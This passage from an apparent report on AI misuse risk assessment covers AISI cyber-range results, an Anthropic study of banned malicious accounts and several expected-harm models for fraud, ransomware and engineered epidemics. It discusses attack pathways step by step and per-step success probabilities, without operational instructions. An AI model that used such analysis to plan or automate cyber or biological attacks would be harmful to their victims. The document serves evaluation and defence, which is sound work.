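The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Three independent gains of that size would multiply to 2.9, but the model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. This is probably because the DNA task pulls the estimate down and the same able people account for much of the success across the tasks. The best estimate from this trial is therefore a modest gain that did not compound.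 The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a typical task and is not a limit on how much AI could help with a longer pathway.

The most consistent evidence that AI helped comes from partial progress. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached every step except the final completion of the DNA task. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the same people appear at every step and nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones. Still, AI seems to have helped people get further through the tasks, if not finish them. It is unknown whether another two months would have turned that progress into completions.

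This trial tested only part of the pathway. Participants did not use the product of one task in the next, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it is closer to three per-step assessments of the same people than to a whole-pathway test. The models are also several generations old now, 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work, and those who used AI more did no better. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into people who usually succeed.

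### When the best models pass every part

In cyber evaluations, leading models now pass nearly all the tests of single skills, so only longer exercises still distinguish between them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, tests both single steps and whole attack pathways. Its single-skill tasks resemble the 50 challenges Google DeepMind used. Its best-known long exercise, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the exercise doesn't test the initial break-in.

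AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps of the attack on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average. One possible reading is that the middle of the attack contains a hard stretch, and that a model which gets past it can often finish. But the seven attempts could also have stopped at quite different points and still averaged 18.

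AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. The single-skill tasks could no longer measure improvement, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt. Each of those six would take an expert at least eight hours.

A model can score perfectly on tests of the individual steps and still fail the whole pathway four times in ten, because small failure rates compound. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. Improving by about two percentage points at each step would therefore double the success rate for the whole pathway. In 50 tries at one step, the weaker model would fail about twice and the stronger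 about once, a difference too small for an assessor to tell them apart.

TechInformed reports that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an average of 22 steps does not mean that a model has done two-thirds of the work. The single-task and network results are also not fully comparable, because AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each of the long single tasks and 100 million for the network. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so part of the rise from three completions to six may be luck.

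| Model | Average progress in "The Last Ones" (of 32 steps) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none in 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not reported | 6 in 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 in 10 |

Two models can differ fairly little on single tasks and much more on the whole pathway. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on expert-level single tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. In the network test, GPT-5.4 had not finished once in ten attempts when Mythos Preview had finished three times.

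GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, shows a gap in the other direction. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the single tasks and kept pace with it on the network up to step 11, but then it stalled and overall got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model can stall because it lacks the skill the next step needs or because it cannot keep a long plan going. AISI cannot tell which from the record of progress alone, and it treats results from its few simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from its many single tasks.

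The two causes lead to different forecasts. If the model lacks a skill, a single step is holding back the attack, and a better tool for that step could make the rest possible. If the model loses track of its work over long tasks, every step is affected, and no test of one step will reveal the problem. An assessor could distinguish the two by starting the model at the step where it stalls, with all the earlier work already done, since a model that passes from there already had the skill.

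The April version of Mythos Preview also failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never reached the equipment, so its failure doesn't show whether it could complete the industrial steps. The later version finished the exercise in three of ten attempts.

A score of zero on one step can also mislead, because the model may still complete the whole pathway. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which the leading models reached on 20 of the 41 on average. An assessor who thought that skill was necessary would have predicted that Kimi K3 would never complete the network "The Last Ones", but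 it finished one attempt in ten. The network's designers deliberately included weaknesses and a path through them, so an attacker can apparently reach the end without that skill.

### A network without a planted route

By the summer of 2026, two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed the full attack in this exercise as well, according to The Decoder. AISI spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger protections and no planted route. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

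So a model that had almost mastered one whole pathway scored nothing on another, on which its successor scored full marks. Scores on narrower tasks rose less abruptly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, compares the same two models on attacks against real products. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. Irregular and AISI used different tasks, so neither result can be calculated from the other. But a moderate rise on narrower tasks alongside a jump from zero to full marks on a whole pathway is roughly what we would expect from the models of unbroken AI runs.

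The attempts were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On the older network, a full-length run by Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. At that price, a model that finished one attempt in ten would need about $850 of computing per success, so that completion rate is not reassuring. It would be more reassuring if failures had consequences. "The Last Ones" imposes no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas a real network might shut the attacker out after the first one.

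AISI calls its December results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve on them. That is fair for what the models can do on this network, but it does not carry over to a real company, because several features of the test made the attack easier. The developers' safeguards were off. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack. The network was small and its software updates dated from before September. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so they could partly skip the opening steps even in this test of the whole pathway.

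The goal was to control one set of systems, and the test did not cover turning that control into money or damage. The models worked alone, and AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be better protected than many real ones.

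### What attackers ask AI to do

Simulations can show which steps a model can do, but not which steps attackers actually hand over to it. The best source for that is a developer's record of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

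Most of this help came early in the pathway. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Four late categories (moving through the network, gaining wider access, extracting data and causing damage) made up 8.7% of all actions.

Whether attackers were using AI where they were stuck depends on which earlier ranking one believes. The Golden Gate Institute marked moving through a network, gaining wider access and extracting data as bottlenecks in targeted phishing, so by its ranking most of this use fell outside the bottlenecks. In Google DeepMind's survey, preparing the tools was the most expensive phase of a famous intrusion, so by that ranking attackers would have been using AI roughly where the cost was highest. The record isn't enough to choose between these rankings, because few requests for help with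 a late step may mean that AI was little use there, that few attackers got that far, or that those who did relied on other tools.

Between the first and second halves of the year, use for developing tools fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%, while use for looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for automated data extraction by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues call this shift subtle and say the concentration on early stages stayed stable all year. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose more, from 33% to 56%. However, that rating is Anthropic's own composite score, and the company says better detection may have contributed to the rise.

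The sample is also limited to attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. It counts what they did with Claude, not how many attacks succeeded. A change in how well Anthropic notices late-stage misuse would look the same in this sample as a change in what attackers do.

One case in the record bears on how the steps of an attack join up. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the highest possible risk score, even though dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many techniques as its 30. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages in sequence and decide what to do next. Even a complete table of techniques would not have set the group apart from those accounts. The standard catalogue has no category for AI carrying work from one stage to the next without a person stepping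 in.

### Ordinary software, from first line to finished product

Software developers publish much of their work, so researchers can trace a gain from the step AI made easier through to the finished product. The best study of this is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not.

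Researchers counted commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. With interactive agents added, the gain reached 140%, and with agents that work alone it reached 180%. The gains were smaller at later steps.

| Stage | Rise with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 65% |
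| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% or 30% |

Accounts of the study differ on the last row, with MIT Sloan giving 30% for releases and LeadDev giving 20%, but either figure is a small fraction of the gain in code. The choice of measure for a step matters nearly as much as the choice of step. Lines of code and commits both measure code writing, yet one grew four times as much as the other.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shrinkage to weak links, the stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. In a constant-elasticity formula with two equally weighted inputs, that value means that raising one input by 180% while the other stays fixed raises output by 24%. Making that input unlimited would raise output by only 26%. The 24% is close to the measured 20% or 30%, but it doesn't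 independently confirm those results, because the elasticity estimate comes from the same data and the equal weights are an assumption. The calculation does show that such a system may already be near its ceiling, in which case an even better tool for writing code would add almost nothing.

The pathway can also end later than it seems to. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use. AI had therefore raised output if the goal is releases, but not yet if the goal is software that people use.

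Delay may explain part of the shortfall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a company that told its staff to double their output. At the rate of AI use in April 2026, pull requests per developer reached about 1.8 times the earlier level, and individual developers doubled their earlier level only after about nine months with the tool. The gain does not seem to come just from developers splitting their work into more pieces to meet the target, since changed lines per developer rose faster than pull requests, and most of the gain began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target. Some of it may reflect longer hours, since developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1 and did more of their work outside office hours. Because the gain took months to develop, a trial that follows new users of a tool for a few weeks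 may measure much less than the eventual gain.

As the title of that study suggests, the next limit in such a company is people's capacity to review what AI has written. But a team can also skip the review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Those requests also closed faster than the ones people wrote alone. Contributors who owned little of the code received less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. The changes may have been small or obviously correct, but we can't tell from the counts.

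The software figures are only a limited guide to attacks. Review slows a company down because the company cares about quality and will have to keep using the code. A scammer can tolerate a good deal of bad output and may skip checks that a legitimate firm would insist on, so gains at an early step could shrink less on the way to a finished fraud than on the way to a software release. But the attacker can't choose to skip limits that other people impose, such as a bank blocking a transfer.

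### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders also have a pathway. Someone has to find a flaw in software, confirm it, write a fix and release it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install the fix. Finding flaws is the step AI has visibly made easier, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances there with recent models.

For a software maker that finds 40 flaws a month and can repair 50 (invented figures), finding is the bottleneck. If AI lets it find 400, repair becomes the bottleneck and the backlog of known flaws grows by 350 a month. Since the flaws already existed, a longer backlog is not dangerous in itself, but it becomes dangerous if attackers with similar tools find the same flaws. Safety then depends mostly on how quickly the repairs arrive.

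The NCSC's advice fits this picture, since Haigh told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. But this is advice rather than a measurement, and how far repair has become the constraint is not yet settled. The study of the company that wanted to double its output gives some evidence against it. Pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6-fold there, more than any other kind, so AI seems to speed up the writing of repairs as well. The researchers could not tell whether those repairs fixed old defects or new ones in code that AI had written, although developers did not follow their AI-written changes with fixes more often than with new features.

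A software patch protects users only after they install it, and AI helps less with installation, which depends on thousands of separate organisations. To find the defenders' current bottleneck, researchers would need monthly counts of flaws found, patches released and patches installed for the same software, from before and after AI tools arrived.

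## Turning per-step results into an estimate of overall risk

Tracing a gain at one step through the rest of a pathway shows an assessor how much more often attacks will succeed. To compare that with other dangers, or with the cost of a safeguard, she also needs to know how many attacks people attempt and how much damage each success does. Analysts of AI misuse mostly combine the three in the same way:

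expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

She works this out once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. The difference is the harm that AI adds. If she is studying several pathways, she adds up the differences.

### Where a gain at one step enters the formula

In the fraud example, where 0.9% of attempts succeed, suppose a crew makes 1,000 attempts a year and takes $2,000 from each success. These figures are invented. AI-written messages raise the chance of success ninefold. They may also save the crew enough time to make more attempts, and bring in enough replies for it to choose richer victims.

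| What changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.9% | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| More people answer | 1,000 | 8.1% | $2,000 | $162,000 |
| The crew also makes more attempts | 1,500 | 8.1% | $2,000 | $243,000 |
| The crew also picks richer victims | 1,500 | 8.1% | $3,000 | $364,500 |

A test of the message step would measure only the ninefold gain, but expected harm has risen about 20-fold. That increase doesn't divide neatly among the three factors. If each had changed alone, the better chance of success would have added $144,000, the extra attempts $9,000 and the richer victims $9,000, for a total of $162,000. The actual increase is $346,500, so more than half of it comes from the factors rising together.

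The number of attempts and the chance of success must also refer to the same starting point. Of the crew's original 1,000 attempts, 90 get an answer, and in 10% of those conversations the crew gets away with the money. Both 1,000 × 0.9% and 90 × 10% give nine successes. An assessor who multiplied 1,000 by the 10% from a test that began with the conversation would predict 100. This mistake is easy to make with simulations such as "The Last Ones", where the attacker starts inside the network.

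### Who could attack, and who would try

Righetti's estimate that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% comes from a formula of this kind. It covers one scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five, acting for no state or organisation, makes a virus and causes an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
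- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year, meaning that they put in at least a month of effort
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Multiplying the number of people by their willingness to attack gives the attempts per year. The laboratory, practical and epidemic rates together give the chance of success, and the harm is measured in deaths. Righetti does the calculation separately for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and for everyone else with enough money. In the AI scenario, a hypothetical trial finds that AI lets an extra ten in every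 hundred science graduates complete the laboratory work within three months. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. This result is well beyond anything in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20%, with AI 40% | 1%, with AI 11% | 0.1%, with AI 1% |
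| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, with AI 0.06 | 0.01, with AI 0.02 |

He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, with or without AI.

The trial would measure only one of these changes, the rise from 1% to 11%. Multiplying out the table and adding the changes one at a time shows how much depends on the others:

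| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates improve in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| Biologists with doctorates improve too | 0.59% |
| Everyone else improves too | 0.69% |
| More graduates and others try | 1.14% |

In this order, the measured gain accounts for about a third of the rise. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement about other effects. He reasons that AI good enough to teach graduates would also help biologists, and that people who know their chances have improved would be more willing to try. He therefore doubles the share who would try among graduates and everyone else, which adds nearly half a percentage point. If an elevenfold improvement doubles the number of people trying, the exponent for new attackers used earlier is about 0.3. No direct evidence supports that figure, but leaving willingness unchanged would also be an assumption.

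In Righetti's published results, AI raises the number of people capable of an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the risk only sevenfold. Risk rises less because the newly capable people are mostly graduates and others, whom he considers much less likely to try than biologists. In his figures, biologists account for about three quarters of the risk without AI and a fifth with it.

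The row for practical obstacles in the published table is almost certainly mislabeled. Its label is "would still be caught or stopped", but the part of the report that derives the values presents them as success rates. Multiplying the table on that basis gives 1.1%, close to the published 1.05%. Read literally, the label means that 33% of biologists and 67% of the others succeed, which gives about 2.4% and implies 2.8 million capable people, nearly three times the published number. There is also a smaller inconsistency in the value for the two less expert groups: the results use 26%, the summary 33%, and the accompanying text 50%, which would give 1.1%, 1.4% and 2.0% respectively.

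Righetti keeps the practical success rate the same in the AI scenario because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Graduates who got through the laboratory work unaided were unusually able and would also have done well afterwards, whereas AI lets less able people through, but it also gives them better help with planning. Allowing for the difference in ability avoids the selection error, but he sets the size of both effects by judgement. If the true rate for graduates and everyone else were 10%, the bottom of his range, the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.6%. At 70%, the top, it would be about 2.6%.

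The length of a trial also matters. Righetti estimates that the number of would-be attackers falls by roughly half each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about a third would spend three months and about 8% would spend a year. In a survey he draws on, the median respondent put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. So most of the expected successes without AI come from the few people who would keep going for at least a year. AI that compressed the same work into three months would reach many more attackers than AI that helped only those few.

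Tests of an AI system can't show how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti estimated this from past attempts to obtain biological weapons, which suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year, and from plots to assassinate American presidents, which suggest about 0.1. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Because this rate is multiplied by other factors to estimate overall risk, its hundredfold range carries over to the result. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it.

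Expected deaths are probably higher than the published results, which are medians. Righetti gives 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, based on 100,000 simulated cases. Expected deaths are an average, and the average of a distribution with a long upper tail is higher than its median. If the chance of an epidemic with AI follows a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such quantities, its average is about two and a half times its median.

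Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% a year without AI to 0.6% with it, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts alone estimated only a threefold rise, from 0.2% to 0.6%, partly because they expected AI to make far fewer people capable, 350,000 instead of 981,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures before giving their own, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Their individual estimates also varied so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

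AI can also raise overall risk by making each successful attack more harmful, which an assessor would miss by looking only at the chance of success. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps identify a more dangerous virus as well. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because Righetti assumes an average death toll of 10 million per epidemic instead of 2.5 million.

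### From benchmark scores to the steps of an attack

Righetti's formula can directly use the results of a laboratory trial with people. But most cyber evaluations score AI systems on puzzles, so someone has to judge what a score means for a human attacker at a particular step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models that use such judgments, each for a different kind of attack, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

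Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that the steps succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques that Guru and colleagues used for Anthropic's records. The team first used threat reports and past cases to estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI. A specialist checked each model.

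To account for AI, they used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Estimators gave a range for the value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. According to Anterola and colleagues, that model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues asked language models to play the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

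A Bayesian network then joins the factors. In this kind of diagram, each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities linked to it. A program draws values for all the factors from one expert's estimates, calculates the harm, repeats this many times and combines the results across experts. Because each draw uses a single expert's estimates, that person's optimism or pessimism carries across all the steps. Walsh's simulation of written attack plans lost this kind of link between steps.

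In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI, and much higher still with a system able to do every task in the benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. So a test that measured only the chance of success would miss part of the harm in some of these scenarios. AI helped most with getting in, running the attacker's code, and causing damage or disruption, though the amount of help varied a lot within each kind of step. The Golden Gate Institute doesn't count the first break-in as a bottleneck in targeted phishing, so for that attack some of the help may be with a step that stops few attackers.

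Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models were more confident than the experts and gave similar chances of success, but they estimated smaller increases in the other factors and so a lower total. Risk models that use the language models' estimates may therefore show less harm than a human panel would have estimated, although nobody knows which would be closer to the truth.

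The method also can't reflect further improvement in AI once models reach the top of a benchmark, even if attackers benefit from it. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so they exclude it as an indicator. On that benchmark, the estimate for a system that can solve every task is now a better guide than the one for 2025.

### Two estimates for the same attack

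Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that an attack on a company's network succeeds in two ways. One uses the step probabilities that Murray and colleagues gave for ransomware:

| Step | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Getting in | 0.60 |
| Running the attacker's code | 0.50 |
| Gaining wider access | 0.70 |
| Moving through the network | 0.65 |
| Collecting data | 0.90 |
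| Extracting it | 0.85 |
| Causing damage or collecting money | 0.80 |
| All steps | 0.084 |

The other estimate, 0.60, comes from AISI's simulated network, which a version of Claude Mythos Preview took over in six of ten attempts. The two estimates differ about sevenfold, and Anterola and colleagues leave the difference as an open question.

Part of the gap arises because the simulation doesn't test getting in, causing damage or collecting money. Leaving out those steps raises the product to 0.17, still far below 0.60. The simulated attacker also faces no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes its task easier. The simulation tested a takeover, not ransomware, and Anterola and colleagues note that the two may have different bottlenecks. When they varied the chances for moving through the network and extracting data, the product ranged only from 0.05 to 0.12. They do not state whether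 the ransomware figures describe attackers with or without AI, and if without, some of the gap is uplift from AI.

Neither number is right for a real company under attack, because the step estimates are expert judgements and the simulation left out defenders. But an assessor has to choose one. Anterola and colleagues use 0.60 in their estimate of total harm, and using 0.084 instead would lower it by about $15 billion.

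### Where the dollar total comes from

That total starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide it among ten pathways, from mass password theft to attacks on critical infrastructure, and choose attempts, success rates and harm per success so that the pathways add up to $500 billion. Then they estimate how many more attempts AI would bring and how often those would succeed.

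For business email impersonation fraud, the estimate assumes two million attempts a year, of which 17% succeed and cause losses of $250,000 each, for a total of $85 billion. It assumes that AI adds 15% more attempts and that 20% of these succeed, adding $15 billion. Across the ten pathways, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds an estimated $67.9 billion a year, about 14% of the baseline.

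Only $18 billion of this depends on the test in the simulated network. In this calculation, a model that never finished the network would still add about $50 billion, and one that always finished would add about $80 billion. The total therefore depends less on this test, the most direct evidence about AI's abilities, than on the assumptions about how many new attempts AI brings. Anterola and colleagues assume that attempts increase by at most 20% on any pathway, but they acknowledge that automated attacks could increase them far more.

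Another assumption is that the improved success rates apply only to the additional attempts, so attackers who were already at work gain nothing from AI. If the higher rates for the three less sophisticated tiers of attackers also applied to existing attempts, the estimate would rise by about $97 billion, to about $164 billion.

The calculation also sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, which raises the total. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malicious software, where Anterola and colleagues think automated defence is most advanced. Halving this part would reduce the total to about $43 billion, and removing it would leave about $18 billion.

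The next step is to adjust the total for who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply each pathway's harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, 2 for a model that anyone can download, and close to 0 for one that only its developer uses. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public-access level to bring the harm down to their reference point of $1 billion a year, a figure they take from a California law's definition of a catastrophe. They present the 1.5% as a target for audits because the factors are their own guesses. Across their whole range for the cost of cybercrime, public access adds between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion of harm, which is well above the reference point. However, the law's figure refers to a single incident, and most of the total comes from many small ones.

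### When the terms have no data

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but assign no values to its terms, and they call the result a diagnosis of what evidence is missing. Nobody has observed a modern attack of the kind they consider, so the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all hypothetical. No later count could correct estimates of them, whereas estimates of cyber risk can be checked against records of breaches and losses.

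They set out how the chance of success would depend on the stages. In an example with invented figures, an attacker passes the information stage 30% of the time and each of three physical stages 1% of the time. Raising the first figure to 90% lifts his overall chance only from 0.3 to 0.9 in a million. This is why they think gains in information may matter little while the physical stages stay hard.

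They add two reasons not to rely on that reassurance. Some physical stages can be completed by more than one route, and giving such a stage a single low probability makes the total too low. If one of the three stages had three independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the total would rise from 0.9 to 2.7 in a million. Automation may also be making the physical stages easier, so the reassurance needs regular checking.

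Their conditions for a future threshold show how relative and absolute gains can be confused. The threshold would apply when simulations show that AI multiplies the chance of a complete attack by more than an agreed factor, such as two, and when the gain is concentrated in the hard stages. They add the second condition because gains at the information stages would otherwise trigger the threshold while leaving the chance of success "unchanged". But under their own product rule, that chance would stay the same only for attackers who already passed those stages almost every time. If the worry is that doubling a tiny probability doesn't matter, a threshold on the absolute chance would express it more directly.

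The measurements needed for such a threshold do not exist yet. Anterola and colleagues found no biological evaluation that covers the full pathway, has been validated by outsiders and still leaves models room to improve. Anthropic's trials come closest. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but the company ran the trials itself on small samples. These ratios also don't measure how much the models raise the chance of success.

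Righetti faced the same lack of data and still published an estimate. The difference seems to come from what each wanted an estimate for. A range from 0.15% to 13% can help someone decide whether safeguards are worth their cost, because even the low end implies a substantial number of expected deaths. But an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular company's model has crossed a threshold.

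### How the assumptions push the results

| Model | Links between steps | Differences between attackers | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Judges practical success for people who have passed the laboratory stage | Three groups by education, all equally persistent | More people try, but safeguards stay the same |
| Murray and colleagues | Join the factors in a network | A separate model for each kind of attack | Attackers, attempts and damage per attack can all rise |
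| Anterola and colleagues, cyber | Ignore correlation between steps | Five tiers, but step probabilities do not depend on the tier | More attempts, but defenders gain nothing from AI |
| Anterola and colleagues, biology | Make each stage depend on the earlier ones | Step probabilities depend on the type of attacker | No estimate |

Multiplying step probabilities without accounting for correlation between steps usually makes the overall estimate too low if the probabilities come from tests of a mixed group. If the probabilities for the late steps come from records of past attacks, the selection error can make the estimate too high. An assessor therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low until she knows where the probabilities came from.

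Dividing attackers into groups helps, but people within each group still differ. Righetti assumes every science graduate is equally likely to try, regardless of ability. He notes that people who think they would succeed may be more likely to try, which would make attackers abler than the average graduate and the estimate too low. But he also mentions research finding that many lone terrorists are incompetent, which would make the estimate too high. If those who try were half as likely to succeed as the average member of their group, the estimated risk would halve with or without AI, and the sevenfold rise would stay the same. If AI helps incompetent people more than able ones, the rise would be larger than sevenfold.

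Defenders and attackers can also adapt in ways these estimates leave out. Righetti deliberately excludes new safeguards to show what they would be worth, so his 1% is not a forecast. Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate is similarly not a forecast, because it assumes that AI gives defenders no help. Righetti's model allows for more people attempting an attack, but it assumes that anyone who fails in the laboratory does no harm, when in reality they might turn to another kind of attack. Righetti says his figure is best seen as a lower bound on total biological risk because it covers only the least capable attackers.

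## Writing and judging the conclusion of a per-step assessment

Few assessments estimate expected harm. Most end with a sentence or two about one step, for instance that a model helps a great deal with phishing emails or very little with laboratory work. Readers tend to treat this as a conclusion about the whole attack, but whether that is justified depends on the other steps, which the assessment did not test.

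### What a result at one step can support

High uplift at one step leads to more attacks only if the same attacker can complete the remaining steps. The message-writing tool let the fraud crew commit ten more frauds a week, but it added none for the newcomer who could move only one payment. Evidence that other people can complete the remaining steps isn't enough. If novices gain a lot from AI-written messages and experienced launderers seldom get caught, an assessor still can't conclude that novices will commit more fraud unless they can hire a launderer.

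When the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, making one step easier raises it as long as the attacker has some chance of passing the others. The novices who tried to rob online bank accounts went from a 1% to a 90% chance of breaking in, but their chance of getting the money out once they were in stayed at 1%. Their overall chance rose from 0.01% to 0.9%. High uplift on one step does show a rise in that case, but the assessor also needs the 1% chance of getting the money out to work out how large the rise is.

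Low uplift is harder to interpret. Suppose a test finds that AI is no help in moving money. The crew already has AI-written messages and completes 60 frauds a week, and the assessor wants to conclude that better AI won't raise that number. She can do so only if four conditions hold:

- every fraud needs the step
- the crew has no other route through it
- the crew can't relieve it with money or with tools other than the AI she tested
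- the step still limits the crew at the time she draws her conclusion

Each of these can fail without any error in the test.

A step may stop being necessary when another one gets easier. Suppose the crew has automated its messages and conversations and can move 600 payments a week, but can research only 400 targets, so research is the limit. A test shows that AI doesn't help with research. But the crew researched its targets because it could write only a few messages and had to make each one count. With 5,000 messages a week, it can write to people it knows nothing about, and its total could rise to 600 payments.

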